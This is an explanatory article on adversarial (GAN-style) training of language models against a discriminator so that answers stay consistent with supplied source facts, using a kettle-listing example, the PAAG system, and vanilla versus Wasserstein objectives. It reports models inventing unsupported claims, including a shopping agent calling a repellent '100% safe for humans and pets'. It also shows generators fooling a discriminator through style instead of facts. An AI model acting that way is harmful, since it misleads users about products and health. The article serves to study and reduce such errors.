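# Training a language model against a discriminator to keep its answers consistent with source facts

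## Fluent answers that contradict their sources, and what a discriminator is

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Shops, hospitals and public bodies use such models to answer questions from material they supply with the question, such as a product listing, a clinical guideline or a set of customer reviews. The answer should agree with this material, the source facts, but sometimes it reads well and does not agree. Researchers call a claim a hallucination if it is false or if the source facts do not support it.

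One remedy, borrowed from image generation, trains two models against each other. A generator writes answers, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from reference answers written by people or a stronger model. The generator's training then uses these classifications as feedback. It is still unclear whether this makes answers more consistent with the source facts or only makes them sound more like reference answers.

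How often models fail in this way depends on the task. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. A program wrote the test documents from a database of invented facts, so Roig knew the right answer to every question in advance. Some questions were about things the documents did not contain. When the documents ran to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the best model made up answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models did so for 5 to 7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model Roig tested made up answers to more than 10% of them. Stronger models have appeared since. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also report that models given text relevant to the question frequently contradict it or add claims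 it does not support.

*Shopping Companion* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, describes a customer with a toddler and a cat who wanted a lizard repellent. The agent recommended a plug-in device as "100% safe for humans and pets", although the only attributes it had looked up were "With Lights, Portable, Eco-Friendly". It had guessed the rest from the product's title.

### The kettle

A smaller case is easier to follow from start to finish. A shop lists a kettle with a capacity of 1.7 litres. A customer asks: "Can I boil two litres at once?" A generator might give any of these answers:

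- "No, it holds 1.7 litres."
- "Yes, two litres is fine."
- "I don't know."

All of these answers are in good English. "No, it holds 1.7 litres" agrees with the listing and can serve as the reference answer. "Yes, two litres is fine" contradicts the listing, and a customer who believes it may spill boiling water on the worktop.

The reply "I don't know" is harder to classify. It contradicts nothing, but it doesn't help the customer, even though the listing answers the question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that such a reply should not count as a hallucination because it expresses uncertainty, which warns the reader that the model may be wrong. Of the 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 agreed that papers should distinguish uncertainty from hallucination, but only four said their own papers had done so.

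Developers can't simply forbid a model to deflect questions, because it may add unsupported claims instead. *MAM-AI* (2026) studied a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. When a new prompt discouraged the Gemma 4 model from deflecting questions, failures through refusal fell from 27 to 7, but failures through unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

### Why ordinary training is lenient with a wrong number

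Generators learn to write by maximizing the likelihood of each next word in their training text. According to *DEL* (2026), a paper on how models learn digits, the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families all use this method.

Take the reference answer "No, it holds 1.7 litres." The model receives the listing, the question and the answer up to some point, say "No, it holds 1." It then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The loss, which is the number that training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability that went to the token in the reference answer:

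loss = −log p(correct token | everything before it)

If the model gives the correct token "7" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of "7" there and of the correct token at every other position in the answer.

The loss is 0.51 whether the model put the remaining 0.4 on "6", on "2" or on the word "purple". A rearranged version of the formula in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) shows why, because it compares the score of the correct token with the pooled scores of all the others. The adjustment lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to the probability the model had given it, regardless of how false the resulting sentence would be.

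Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, object that the usual loss penalises confusing 3 with 4 as much as confusing 3 with 7. They add a term that penalises the model according to the distance between the numbers, and report better accuracy in arithmetic, clock reading and questions about charts. This is useful, but it would not prevent the errors about the kettle. A capacity of 1.8 litres is close to 1.7 but still contradicts the listing, and in "Yes, two litres is fine" the word "Yes" is what misleads the customer.

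The same problem extends beyond numbers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed that the likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym.

Averaging the loss over tokens makes the problem worse because it can hide an error in the one token that matters. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to nine of them but only 0.05 to the one digit that matters. The average loss is about 0.39. A model that gave every token a probability of about 0.67 would have the same average loss but would usually get the digit right.

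Likelihood training rewards a generator for using the source facts, since one that uses the listing predicts "7" better than one that guesses. This holds only if the reference answers stick to the source, and often they don't. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems trained to summarise BBC articles in one sentence, with the journalists' own introductions as reference summaries. Those introductions often contain true details that the article lacks, and a system trained on them learns to add details too. Human annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found that more than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinated content. Those systems were far weaker than current ones, but newer models trained on such references have the same incentive to add details.

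The most important gap here is that likelihood training scores the model only on reference answers, so it never penalizes the generator for writing "Yes, two litres is fine". A discriminator, by contrast, scores answers that the generator has produced.

### Faithful to the source, or true

Faithfulness, also called factual consistency, is agreement between an answer and the source facts supplied with the question. Factuality is agreement with the world, whatever the source says. For most questions, a faithful answer is also factual, but when the source is wrong, a faithful answer repeats the error.

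Suppose the shop made a typing error and the kettle really holds 1.5 litres. The answer "No, it holds 1.7 litres" is then faithful to the source but untrue. If the model answered 1.5 litres, drawing on the manufacturer's specification in its training data, the answer would be unfaithful even though it is true.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) took facts about Czech and Slovak local matters, swapped in wrong names, dates and places, and asked nine open-weight models to write up both versions as sentences. Another model, Kimi K3, graded the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Outputs from true inputs averaged 4.49 and those from false inputs 4.44, and for the largest models the gap was only 0.02. The models mostly repeated what they were given, with some exceptions. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain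 to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

The better choice between the two depends on the developer's use. Maynez and colleagues accept additions from background knowledge if they are true and improve the summary, though over 90% of the added material in their study was wrong. A shop has good reason to prefer faithfulness, because once staff correct a listing, every later answer will follow it.

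Unfaithful answers also come in two kinds, usually called intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations (Alansari and Luqman, 2025, *Large Language Models Hallucination*). An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "Yes, two litres is fine" does. An extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a promise that the kettle switches itself off, which may even be true. The shopping agent's safety claim was extrinsic. The medical assistant in *MAM-AI* produced many intrinsic hallucinations. Before any change to the prompt, an automatic checker attributed 91 of Gemma 3n's failures to contradicting the passages it had received, compared with 51 for Gemma 4.

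A discriminator that compares an answer with the source facts can at best train the generator to be faithful to those facts. If a kettle's product listing has a misprint, a well-trained generator will repeat it, because the discriminator has no access to the real kettle.

### The game between generator and discriminator

The training method goes back to *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). It used a generator that turned random noise into images, such as handwritten digits and faces. A discriminator received a mix of generated images and real ones from a training collection, and estimated the probability that each was real.

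The two models train in turns, each staying fixed while the other learns. Training rewards the discriminator for giving real images a high probability of being real and generated images a low one. It rewards the generator when the discriminator gives a generated image a high probability of being real. The turns then repeat, so the discriminator next trains against a slightly better generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each of whom improves because the other does.

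In theory, if both models are flexible enough, the game ends with the generator reproducing the distribution of the training data. The discriminator can then do no better than answer "one half" every time. Training doesn't work out this neatly in practice, but it has the same aim.

The pair is known as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. "Adversarial" refers to this training game, in which the discriminator is the generator's adversary. In AI safety, the word also commonly describes attacks in which someone feeds a model inputs designed to make it misbehave. This training involves no such attacks and does not by itself make the generator harder to attack.

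In question answering, reference answers replace the real images and the generator's answers replace the generated ones. The discriminator learns from examples what makes an answer bad, so no one has to write a formula for it. It can also score a whole answer, whereas the likelihood loss is computed token by token.

### Resemblance is not yet agreement with the facts

This training can reward wrong answers, because the generator does well when its answers look like reference answers. A satisfied customer would write "Yes, two litres is fine" about a larger kettle, but the same answer is wrong for a kettle that holds less.

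Suppose a thousand customers ask whether their kettle will boil two litres, and the reference answers say yes in 600 cases and no in 400. A generator could ignore every listing, say yes at random 60% of the time, and copy the customers' phrasing. A discriminator that saw only the answers could not distinguish the generator's answers from the reference answers, even though the generator would be wrong about 48% of the time. Showing the discriminator the question as well would not help, because customers ask the same question about a 1.7-litre kettle and a 2.5-litre one.

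Resemblance to the reference examples therefore has to depend on the facts, which can be done by showing the discriminator the listing together with the answer. The reference examples rarely pair "Yes, two litres is fine" with "capacity: 1.7 litres", so the discriminator has a basis for rejecting that combination.

Even this doesn't ensure that the discriminator checks answers against the listing. Training will settle on whatever cue most easily separates generated answers from reference answers. If the generated answers are longer or stiffer, the discriminator can identify them by length or style without using the listing. The answer "I don't know" is consistent with every listing, so whether the discriminator rejects it depends mainly on how often the people who wrote the reference answers said the same.

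Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Product-Aware Answer Generation in E-Commerce Question-Answering*, applied the idea to generated answers in PAAG, a system that answers shoppers' questions from reviews and product attributes. PAAG learns partly from a "consistency discriminator", which they added because they had found the likelihood loss insufficient for both problems in the kettle example. Models trained with that loss could give fluent answers that conflict with the facts, and they tended to give empty ones such as "I don't know".

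## Choosing the examples and facts the discriminator sees

A discriminator can learn only the distinctions its training examples contain. Before choosing a loss, a developer has to decide which answers to label as good, which to label as bad, and which facts to supply with them. Gao and colleagues describe these choices for PAAG in enough detail to show where they can go wrong.

### How PAAG represents facts and answers

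PAAG turns all text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and its discriminator receives only these vectors. Some of the facts are attributes, each with a name and a value, such as "capacity: 1.7". PAAG weights each attribute by how well its name matches the question. For "Can I boil two litres at once?", the capacity might get a weight of 0.8, while the colour and the wattage share the rest. PAAG then uses these weights to average the vectors for the values into a single vector, m. The name "capacity" affects the weights but is not included in m, so the discriminator receives 1.7 without a label for what it measures.

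The other facts come from reviews. PAAG weights the words in each review by their relevance to the question, then weights the reviews the same way and adds them up into a second vector, c. This compresses the facts a lot. In the training data, which came from a shopping site, products had nine attributes on average, and 79% of the examples had more than ten relevant reviews.

The positive examples are the reference answers, which a separate network encodes as vectors. One set of negative examples comes from PAAG's decoder, the part of the generator that writes the answer, and the other comes from a decoder that works the same way but receives no facts as it writes.

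A convolutional network then slides small filters across the answer's word vectors. Each filter responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring words, and the network keeps only its strongest response anywhere in the answer. Together these responses form a vector N, and the discriminator's score is

D = W · relu(N + m + c) + b

Training sets the numbers in W and b, and relu replaces every negative number with zero. The score has no upper or lower limit because PAAG uses the Wasserstein objective.

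One weakness is that the reference answers and the generated ones pass through different networks, so the discriminator would receive different vectors even if the generator wrote a reference answer word for word. Gao and colleagues add a trained transformation that maps the reference vectors into the same space as the generated ones, but traces of their origin may remain. The discriminator could use these to separate the two sets without comparing either with the facts. Passing both through one network as plain text avoids this problem but makes it harder to train the generator from the discriminator's score.

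### How well the formula compares them

The formula adds the vectors N, m and c position by position, so it can compare an answer with the facts only within a single position.

Suppose the first position of N holds the volume given in the answer, and the first position of the facts holds the kettle's 1.7-litre capacity with a minus sign. The sum is 2 − 1.7 = 0.3 for "Yes, two litres is fine" and zero for an answer that gives 1.7 litres. If W has a negative weight at that position, the score falls when an answer overstates the capacity. An answer that gives 1.5 litres produces −0.2, which relu turns into zero, so the discriminator misses that error unless another position holds the same quantities with the signs reversed.

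This also requires matching quantities to be in matching positions. The formula has no weights that could rearrange m and c before adding them, so the filters that produce N have to fit how the facts are arranged. An unrelated review can also disturb the sum, because c is added to the same positions.

In the worst case, all the sums are positive and relu changes nothing. The score then splits into W · N, which depends only on the answer, and W · (m + c), which depends only on the facts. The facts raise or lower every answer's score by the same amount, so they cannot affect which answer scores higher.

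Multiplying the answer's vector by the listing's works better here than adding them. *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (2018), a paper on image generation, uses an inner product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Suppose the question is whether a kettle holds at least two litres. In one position, the answer's vector holds +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the listing's vector holds +1 for a kettle of at least two litres and −1 for a smaller one. The product of these two numbers is positive exactly when the answer is right. A language model used as a discriminator is even more flexible, because it can read the question, listing and answer as one text and relate any word in the answer to any word in the listing.

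### What a discriminator can learn without the facts

In the example of the thousand customers, a discriminator that saw only the answers could not distinguish the careless generator's from the references. If it also sees the listings, it can compare the answers for the 400 small kettles, where about 240 of the generator's answers are yes and none of the reference answers are.

Without the listings, the discriminator can still learn to reject clumsy English or a claim that a kettle holds five hundred litres, because such answers are implausible for any kettle. But "Yes, two litres is fine" is plausible for kettles in general, so the discriminator has to give it the same score whichever kettle the customer is asking about.

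### Negative examples for the kettle

A discriminator that is given the source facts can compare an answer with them, but the negative examples determine whether it needs to. The table shows a reference answer followed by four kinds of negative example.

| Example | Capacity in the listing | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 1.7 litres | "No, it holds 1.7 litres." |
| Generated answer | 1.7 litres | "Yes, two litres is fine." |
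| Answer written without the facts | 1.7 litres | "Yes, most kettles can do that." |
| Another product's listing | 2.5 litres | "No, it holds 1.7 litres." |
| One value swapped | 1.7 litres | "No, it holds 1.5 litres." |

Generated answers are the obvious choice for negatives because they contain the generator's own mistakes. But every generated answer is labelled negative, even if it is correct. If the generator writes "No, it holds 1.7 litres" and the reference answer is the same, that sentence appears as both a positive and a negative. As the generator improves, more of the negatives will be correct, and the discriminator will have to rely more on style to tell them from the positives.

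Answers written without the facts should contain more errors, because the model has to guess. Using them as negative examples trains the discriminator not to accept an answer just because it is fluent and typical. But some guesses are right. The careless generator in the example above ignores every listing and is still right for 52% of customers, so about half of its answers would be true but labeled negative.

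A newer method, *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), controls how much guessing goes into each example. It uses two models to write one text, one with the source and one without. Each token comes from the model without the source with probability α, and otherwise from the model with it. The model with the source might write "No, it holds" and the other might continue with "2". The result is fluent and mostly faithful, with an error in the middle.

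Duong and colleagues found that the amount of guessing matters, with α values between 0.4 and 0.6 working best. When α was low, the negatives were too similar to the references, and training made the model repetitive. When α was high, the negatives were so easy to recognise that the model learned little. In a small evaluation of 125 table descriptions, human annotators found the new model's version more faithful in 40% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15%, with the rest tied.

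This method directly raises the probability of the reference relative to the negative, without a discriminator, so its best value of α may not carry over to adversarial training. The best value varies even among similar methods. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of mixture to train a model that asks clarifying questions, and reported its main results with α at 0.7. Its model without the source had already learned to write such questions, which may be why *RAC* could use more of that model's words.

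### Pairing a true answer with the wrong product

Pairing a human-written answer with another product's listing creates a negative example that the discriminator cannot reject for its style. "No, it holds 1.7 litres" is a positive example with the listing for a 1.7-litre kettle and a negative one with the listing for a 2.5-litre kettle. The discriminator can tell the two apart only by comparing the answer with the listing.

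The idea comes from image generation. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, trained a model to draw birds and flowers from descriptions. They argued that early in training a discriminator ignores the description, because generated images look so bad that it can reject them without it. Later it has to learn whether an image matches its description, but the ordinary examples never isolate that question. They therefore added real images with the wrong descriptions and trained the discriminator to score them as fake. It learns by raising

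log s_r + ½ [log(1 − s_w) + log(1 − s_f)]

where s_r is its score for a real image with the right text, s_w for a real image with the wrong text, and s_f for a generated image with the right text. The two kinds of negative each get half the weight of the positives.

Other work on image generation supports this. *Inferring Semantic Layout for Hierarchical Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2018) reports that mismatched pairs substantially improved images generated from text and made training more stable. *On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning* (2024) tested whether a discriminator learns to use the condition when given it only as an input. The discriminator did not recognise all the shuffled pairs as false, and the paper proposes training on such pairs as fakes. *DF-GAN* (2020) also lists a fourth combination, a generated example with the wrong text. This probably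 adds little, since the discriminator can reject it for either reason.

*Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN* (Dai, Fidler and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to text generation. For each image, the discriminator learned from human captions of that image, generated captions, and human captions of other images. Human judges preferred the resulting captions to those of a likelihood-trained model in 61% of comparisons. But wrong details, such as the colour of a hat or the number of people, remained a major kind of error.

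Dai and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few examples of each detail, and that rewarding variety may have encouraged the generator to add more details and get some wrong. Random pairing may also have contributed, because the discriminator can reject a baseball caption paired with a picture of a kitchen without counting people. Similarly, it can reject the kettle answer by topic alone when the answer is paired with the listing for a dress, so it needs listings for other kettles to learn to check the capacity.

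Closer pairs create a different problem, because the answer may still be true of the listing it is paired with. For example, many kettles hold 1.7 litres. If the reference answers in the thousand-customer example were only "yes" or "no", shuffling the listings at random would leave 52% of the answers correct.

An experiment with commonsense statements shows what such negatives can change. Colon-Hernandez, Lieberman and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Transformer Language Models for Contextual Commonsense Inference*, trained a generator to read a short story and write statements that follow from it, such as that the red team is capable of winning the game. For extra negatives they shuffled the subjects and objects among the statements. They then tested whether the discriminator could tell true statements from false ones:

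| Training | Discriminator accuracy | BLEU score of the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no shuffled negatives | 0.481 | 31.28 |
| Adversarial, with shuffled negatives | 0.690 | 31.34 |
| Shuffled negatives, no adversarial training | 0.794 | 31.47 |

The shuffled negatives made the discriminator much better at recognising false statements, but the generated text hardly changed. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the text shares with a reference, so it could have missed an improvement in truthfulness. The discriminator was also more accurate without adversarial training. This may be because adversarial training labels every generated statement as fake, including true ones, which conflicts with learning to recognise falsehoods. These models are old and small, and Colon-Hernandez and colleagues used a simple version of the method, so the size of the effects may not carry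 over.

### Changing a single value

To teach the discriminator about numbers, a developer can change one value and leave everything else alone. *RePair* (2026) applies the same principle to training search systems. When a system retrieves the wrong item, an editor changes only the attribute that caused the error. For the kettle, this means changing the capacity from 1.7 to another value while keeping the brand, colour and wording.

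A program can create a mismatch by changing a fact in either the answer or the product listing. Changing the answer can give "No, it holds 1.5 litres", which is the kind of error a generator might make. But if the program inserts capacities that real kettles never have, such as 1.93 litres, the discriminator can spot them without the listing. Changing the listing keeps the human answer intact, although an odd value there can also reveal that the example was altered. Using both methods, with values from real products, makes it harder for the discriminator to spot altered examples without comparing the answer with the listing.

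The new value also has to make the answer false. If the listing changes from 1.7 to 1.8 litres, "No, it holds 1.7 litres" becomes false but a plain "No" is still right. To make the plain "No" false, the new capacity has to be at least two litres.

Simple rules can produce many such edits. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) uses three rules to corrupt passages when testing systems that answer from retrieved documents. The rules replace a name with another of the same type, change a number, or insert a negation. Many sentences contain nothing the rules can change, so the test program records whether each edit was made. Training data needs the same record. If a customer asks whether the lid locks and the answer is "Yes, it does", the number rule changes nothing, and a program that didn't check for this would label a true answer as false.

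A language model can write more varied negatives. In an example from *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025), the question was when AM General produced a civilian Humvee, and the source passage said it did so in 1992 after lobbying by Arnold Schwarzenegger. A model wrote three negatives. The first gave the year as 1989, the second gave the right year but added a promise about a film, and the third said Schwarzenegger owned two of the first vehicles.

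Fu trained a model to separate its internal representations of good and bad answers, again without a discriminator. On one test, whose passages contradict common knowledge, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 57% to 76%. A better prompt alone raised it to 69%. Fu used all three kinds of negative example together, so the result does not show how much the changed years contributed.

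The answer about owning two vehicles is true according to the passage but does not answer the question. In the kettle example, "It comes in red" would be the same kind of answer. A discriminator cannot reject such answers without the question, and in PAAG the question affects the score only indirectly, through the weights and the generator's vectors.

Changing the listing's values does not teach the discriminator to reject "I don't know" either, since that reply agrees with any listing. Rejecting it requires separate examples. When the listing gives the capacity, "I don't know" can be a negative example. If the developer deletes the capacity, "The listing doesn't say" becomes the right answer, and "No, it holds 1.7 litres" becomes an unsupported claim.

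### When the source does not support the reference answer

The reference answers discussed so far agree with the listing, but those in PAAG's data are often based on something other than the listing, because other customers wrote them and most of the questions ask about a buyer's experience.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, a woman more than five months pregnant asked whether she could wear a dress. One review said that it suited pregnant women. The reference answer, "You can wear it until your child is born", claims more than the review and the attributes support. PAAG answered, "I can wear it, I am pregnant." A version without the discriminator also produced an answer claiming to be pregnant, so the pattern probably comes from the reference answers. Training against the discriminator did not remove the pattern and put little pressure on the model to change it, since the discriminator's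 positive examples include replies of this kind.

English-language data has the same problem. *Addressing Complex and Subjective Product-Related Queries with Customer Reviews* (2015) quotes an Amazon customer's reply to someone asking whether a bicycle would suit a 5'8" daughter. It began, "My wife is 5'5" and the seat is set pretty low". The reply is useful to the person asking, but no product listing could support it.

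The scale of the problem is hard to measure. For *AmazonQA*, Gupta, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) collected 923,000 questions about Amazon products, with answers that people had written independently of the reviews. A classifier marked about 570,000 of the questions as at least partly answerable from the reviews, and about 72% of those marks were correct. Even when the reviews do answer a question, the customer's answer may be different. A review might state the kettle's capacity while the customer replies, "No, I tried it and it boiled over."

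A discriminator trained on this reply learns that good answers contain personal stories. It may then give a lower score to "No, it holds 1.7 litres", although that answer is more faithful. The reply also makes mismatched pairs less useful, because "We love ours" suits almost every product and does not become false when the listing changes.

A developer can drop the unsupported answers or rewrite them. Dropping them is simpler, but it removes many questions about comfort, fit and durability, so the discriminator learns little about those topics. Rewriting keeps the questions, and a stronger model can turn "No, I tried it and it boiled over" into "No, it holds 1.7 litres." The stronger model should also write some of the negative examples, because if it writes only the positive ones, the discriminator can learn to recognise its style. Both options require checking whether the facts support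 each answer, either by hand or with a detector such as the one in *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which was trained on synthetic examples.

### A checklist for building the training set

1. Divide the products into training and test sets before creating any negatives. Gupta and colleagues did this so that a model could not rely on what it had learned about a product elsewhere.
2. Give the discriminator the question, the answer and the facts, including the names of the attributes. Process reference and generated answers in the same way.
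3. Check the reference answers against the facts. Rewrite or drop the unsupported ones, and record which kinds of question lose the most examples.
4. Include generated answers, and replace them with new ones as the generator changes.
5. Pair each reference answer with a similar product's listing, and with its own listing after changing one relevant value. Keep the pair only if the answer is now false.
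6. Add deflections such as "I don't know" as negatives where the facts contain the answer. Where they don't, use a reply that says so as a positive.
7. Train a second discriminator on the answers alone. Test it on reference answers that each appear once with the right listing and once with a wrong one. It should score exactly 50%, and the full discriminator should do much better. If it doesn't, it is not using the facts.
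8. Repeat the test with the listings alone, to find out whether the edited ones are recognisable by themselves.
9. Measure accuracy separately for each kind of negative. A high average can hide a discriminator that recognises the generator's style but misses a wrong capacity.

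## Choosing between the vanilla and the Wasserstein objective

The developer needs a formula that turns the discriminator's scores into a loss for each model. The vanilla objective, from the original GAN paper, treats the score as a probability, while the Wasserstein objective treats it as an unbounded number. Gao and colleagues chose the Wasserstein objective for PAAG because a vanilla discriminator that becomes too confident can stop giving the generator a useful signal. This does happen, but the original GAN paper already included a partial remedy.

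### The vanilla objective

Let x stand for a listing, a question and an answer together, and let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference answer. To keep the derivation simple, suppose that generated answers are the only negative examples. The two models then compete over one quantity:

V = mean_ref[log D(x)] + mean_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

Here mean_ref is the average over reference examples, and mean_gen is the average over generated ones. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it.

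Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator. If x has probability p among the reference examples and q among the generated ones, it contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D = p / (p + q)

The careless generator ignores every listing and answers "yes" to 60% of customers. For the small kettles, the reference answer is never "yes", so the best discriminator gives "yes" a probability of 0 of being a reference answer, and "no" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 0.71. If the discriminator doesn't see the listings, p and q are equal for each answer, so the best it can do is give both a probability of one half.

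Putting the best D back into V shows what the generator is minimising. Let m be the even mixture (p + q)/2. Then log(p/(p + q)) equals log(p/m) − log 2, and the same step works for the generated examples, so

V = −log 4 + 2 JSD

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) averages the mean of log(p/m) over reference examples and the mean of log(q/m) over generated ones. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they share no examples. For the careless generator it is about 0.21 if the examples include the listings and 0 if they don't.

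### Where the divergence gives no direction

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the weakness of this measure with two parallel lines. The real data are points spread evenly along a vertical line at horizontal position 0. The generator produces points along a vertical line at horizontal position θ and has to learn to set θ to 0.

Unless θ is 0, the lines share no points. At every real point q is 0, so m is half of p and log(p/m) is log 2. At every generated point p is 0, so log(q/m) is also log 2. The divergence is therefore log 2 at any nonzero distance between the lines, and moving θ slightly closer to 0 doesn't change it.

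Arjovsky and colleagues propose the earth-mover distance, or Wasserstein-1 distance, instead. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. Each point on the generated line has to move |θ| sideways, so the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves.

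The same contrast appears with capacities. Suppose every reference answer gives 1.7 litres, while the generator gives that figure half the time and a wrong one otherwise. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.22 whatever the wrong figure is. If the distance between two answers is the difference in litres, the earth-mover distance is 0.05 when the wrong figure is 1.8 and 7.65 when it is 17.

### From moving earth to scoring answers

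Searching through all the ways to move the earth is impractical, but the same distance has a second form, called the dual:

W = largest possible value of mean_ref[D(x)] − mean_gen[D(x)]

The search now covers every 1-Lipschitz scoring function D, meaning that the scores of any two examples differ by no more than the distance between the examples.

If a plan for moving the earth pairs a reference point x with a generated point y, the limit guarantees that D(x) − D(y) is no larger than the distance from x to y. Averaged over all pairs, this means the gap between the mean scores can't exceed the average distance the plan moves the earth. The two forms are related because this holds for every plan, and Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that the best scoring function makes the gap equal to the smallest average distance any plan can achieve.

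In the parallel-lines example with θ above 0, the function D = −(horizontal position) gives the real line an average score of 0 and the generated line an average score of −θ. The gap between the two averages is θ, and the score rises steadily from the generated line to the real line.

In the Wasserstein objective, the discriminator D can be a neural network. Its loss is mean_gen[D(x)] − mean_ref[D(x)], and the generator's loss is −mean_gen[D(x)]. Neither loss uses logarithms or probabilities. The method depends on enforcing the limit on D's slope, because without it the discriminator could lower its loss forever by scaling up all its scores.

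### Enforcing the slope limit

Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the slope limit by weight clipping, which forces each of the discriminator's weights back into a narrow range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, after every update. This bounds the slope, but the bound is unknown and depends on the network, so the result estimates the Wasserstein distance only up to a scale factor. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough.

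Weight clipping can make the discriminator's slope very small. In a chain of three layers with one weight each, clipping at 0.01 limits the slope to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one millionth. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reports training 12-layer networks with three different clipping ranges. In each case, the gradients either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipping also pushed the weights to the two ends of the range, so the discriminator could represent only very simple functions.

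Their replacement was the gradient penalty. It picks a random point x′ on the straight line between a reference example and a generated one, measures the slope of D there, and adds

λ (slope at x′ − 1)²

to the discriminator's loss, with λ set to 10. A slope of 1.5 costs 2.5 and a slope of 0.2 costs 6.4.

The target slope is exactly 1 because of the dual form. If the optimal plan moves earth from x to y, the best D must differ between x and y by the full distance between them. Since its slope cannot exceed 1, it must equal 1 all the way along the line from x to y. In practice, the program pairs examples at random, so most of its lines are not part of the optimal plan. Gulrajani and colleagues tried penalising only slopes above 1 and found no statistically significant difference.

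### What happens when the discriminator is confident

The usual argument against the vanilla objective is that it can saturate, meaning the discriminator becomes so confident that changes in the answer barely affect the generator's loss.

A vanilla discriminator computes an unbounded score s, called the logit, and converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose it gives the answer "Yes, two litres is fine" a probability of 0.001, so s is about −6.9. The generator learns from the gradient, which is the rate at which its loss changes with s.

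Under the minimax loss, which uses the same V for both models, the generator minimises log(1 − D). The gradient of that loss with respect to s has size D, here 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this and recommended minimising −log D instead, which is called the non-saturating loss. Its gradient has size 1 − D, here 0.999. Under the Wasserstein objective the generator minimises −s, so the gradient always has size 1.

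| Generator's loss | Gradient size when D = 0.001 | When D = 0.5 | When D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, log(1 − D) | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Non-saturating, −log D | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein, −s | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any single answer, the two vanilla losses, minimax and non-saturating, push in the same direction and differ only in strength, as *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) points out. Over a batch, the minimax loss puts most of its weight on answers that the discriminator already takes for references, while the non-saturating loss puts most on answers that it rejects.

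The non-saturating loss therefore avoids saturation in this example almost as well as the Wasserstein objective. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) notes that many criticisms of "standard GANs" apply only to the minimax loss, although most programs use the non-saturating one. In the paper's experiment on the parallel-lines problem, the non-saturating generator moved onto the line of real data, even though the Jensen-Shannon divergence has zero gradient while the two lines are apart.

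This is possible because D can stay nearly flat while s changes. When s rises from −7 to −6, D rises from about 0.0009 to 0.0025, but −log D falls by almost 1.

### What the non-saturating loss leaves open

The table covers only one step of the calculation. The generator's gradient also depends on how s changes with the answer, and that slope can be small or erratic. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) froze partly trained image generators and trained a new discriminator against each. As the discriminator improved, the minimax gradient shrank by several orders of magnitude. The non-saturating gradient grew and became noisier, and updates that used it made the images worse.

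They also prove that this gradient can have infinite variance, but the proof assumes that the errors in the discriminator's output and in its slope are independent. They concede that this assumption is too strong, so the experiment is better evidence. Fedus and colleagues found something similar on artificial data, where the non-saturating loss worked with five discriminator updates per generator update but did worse with a hundred. The loss also fitted the data less well than the penalised methods did when the data had many dimensions.

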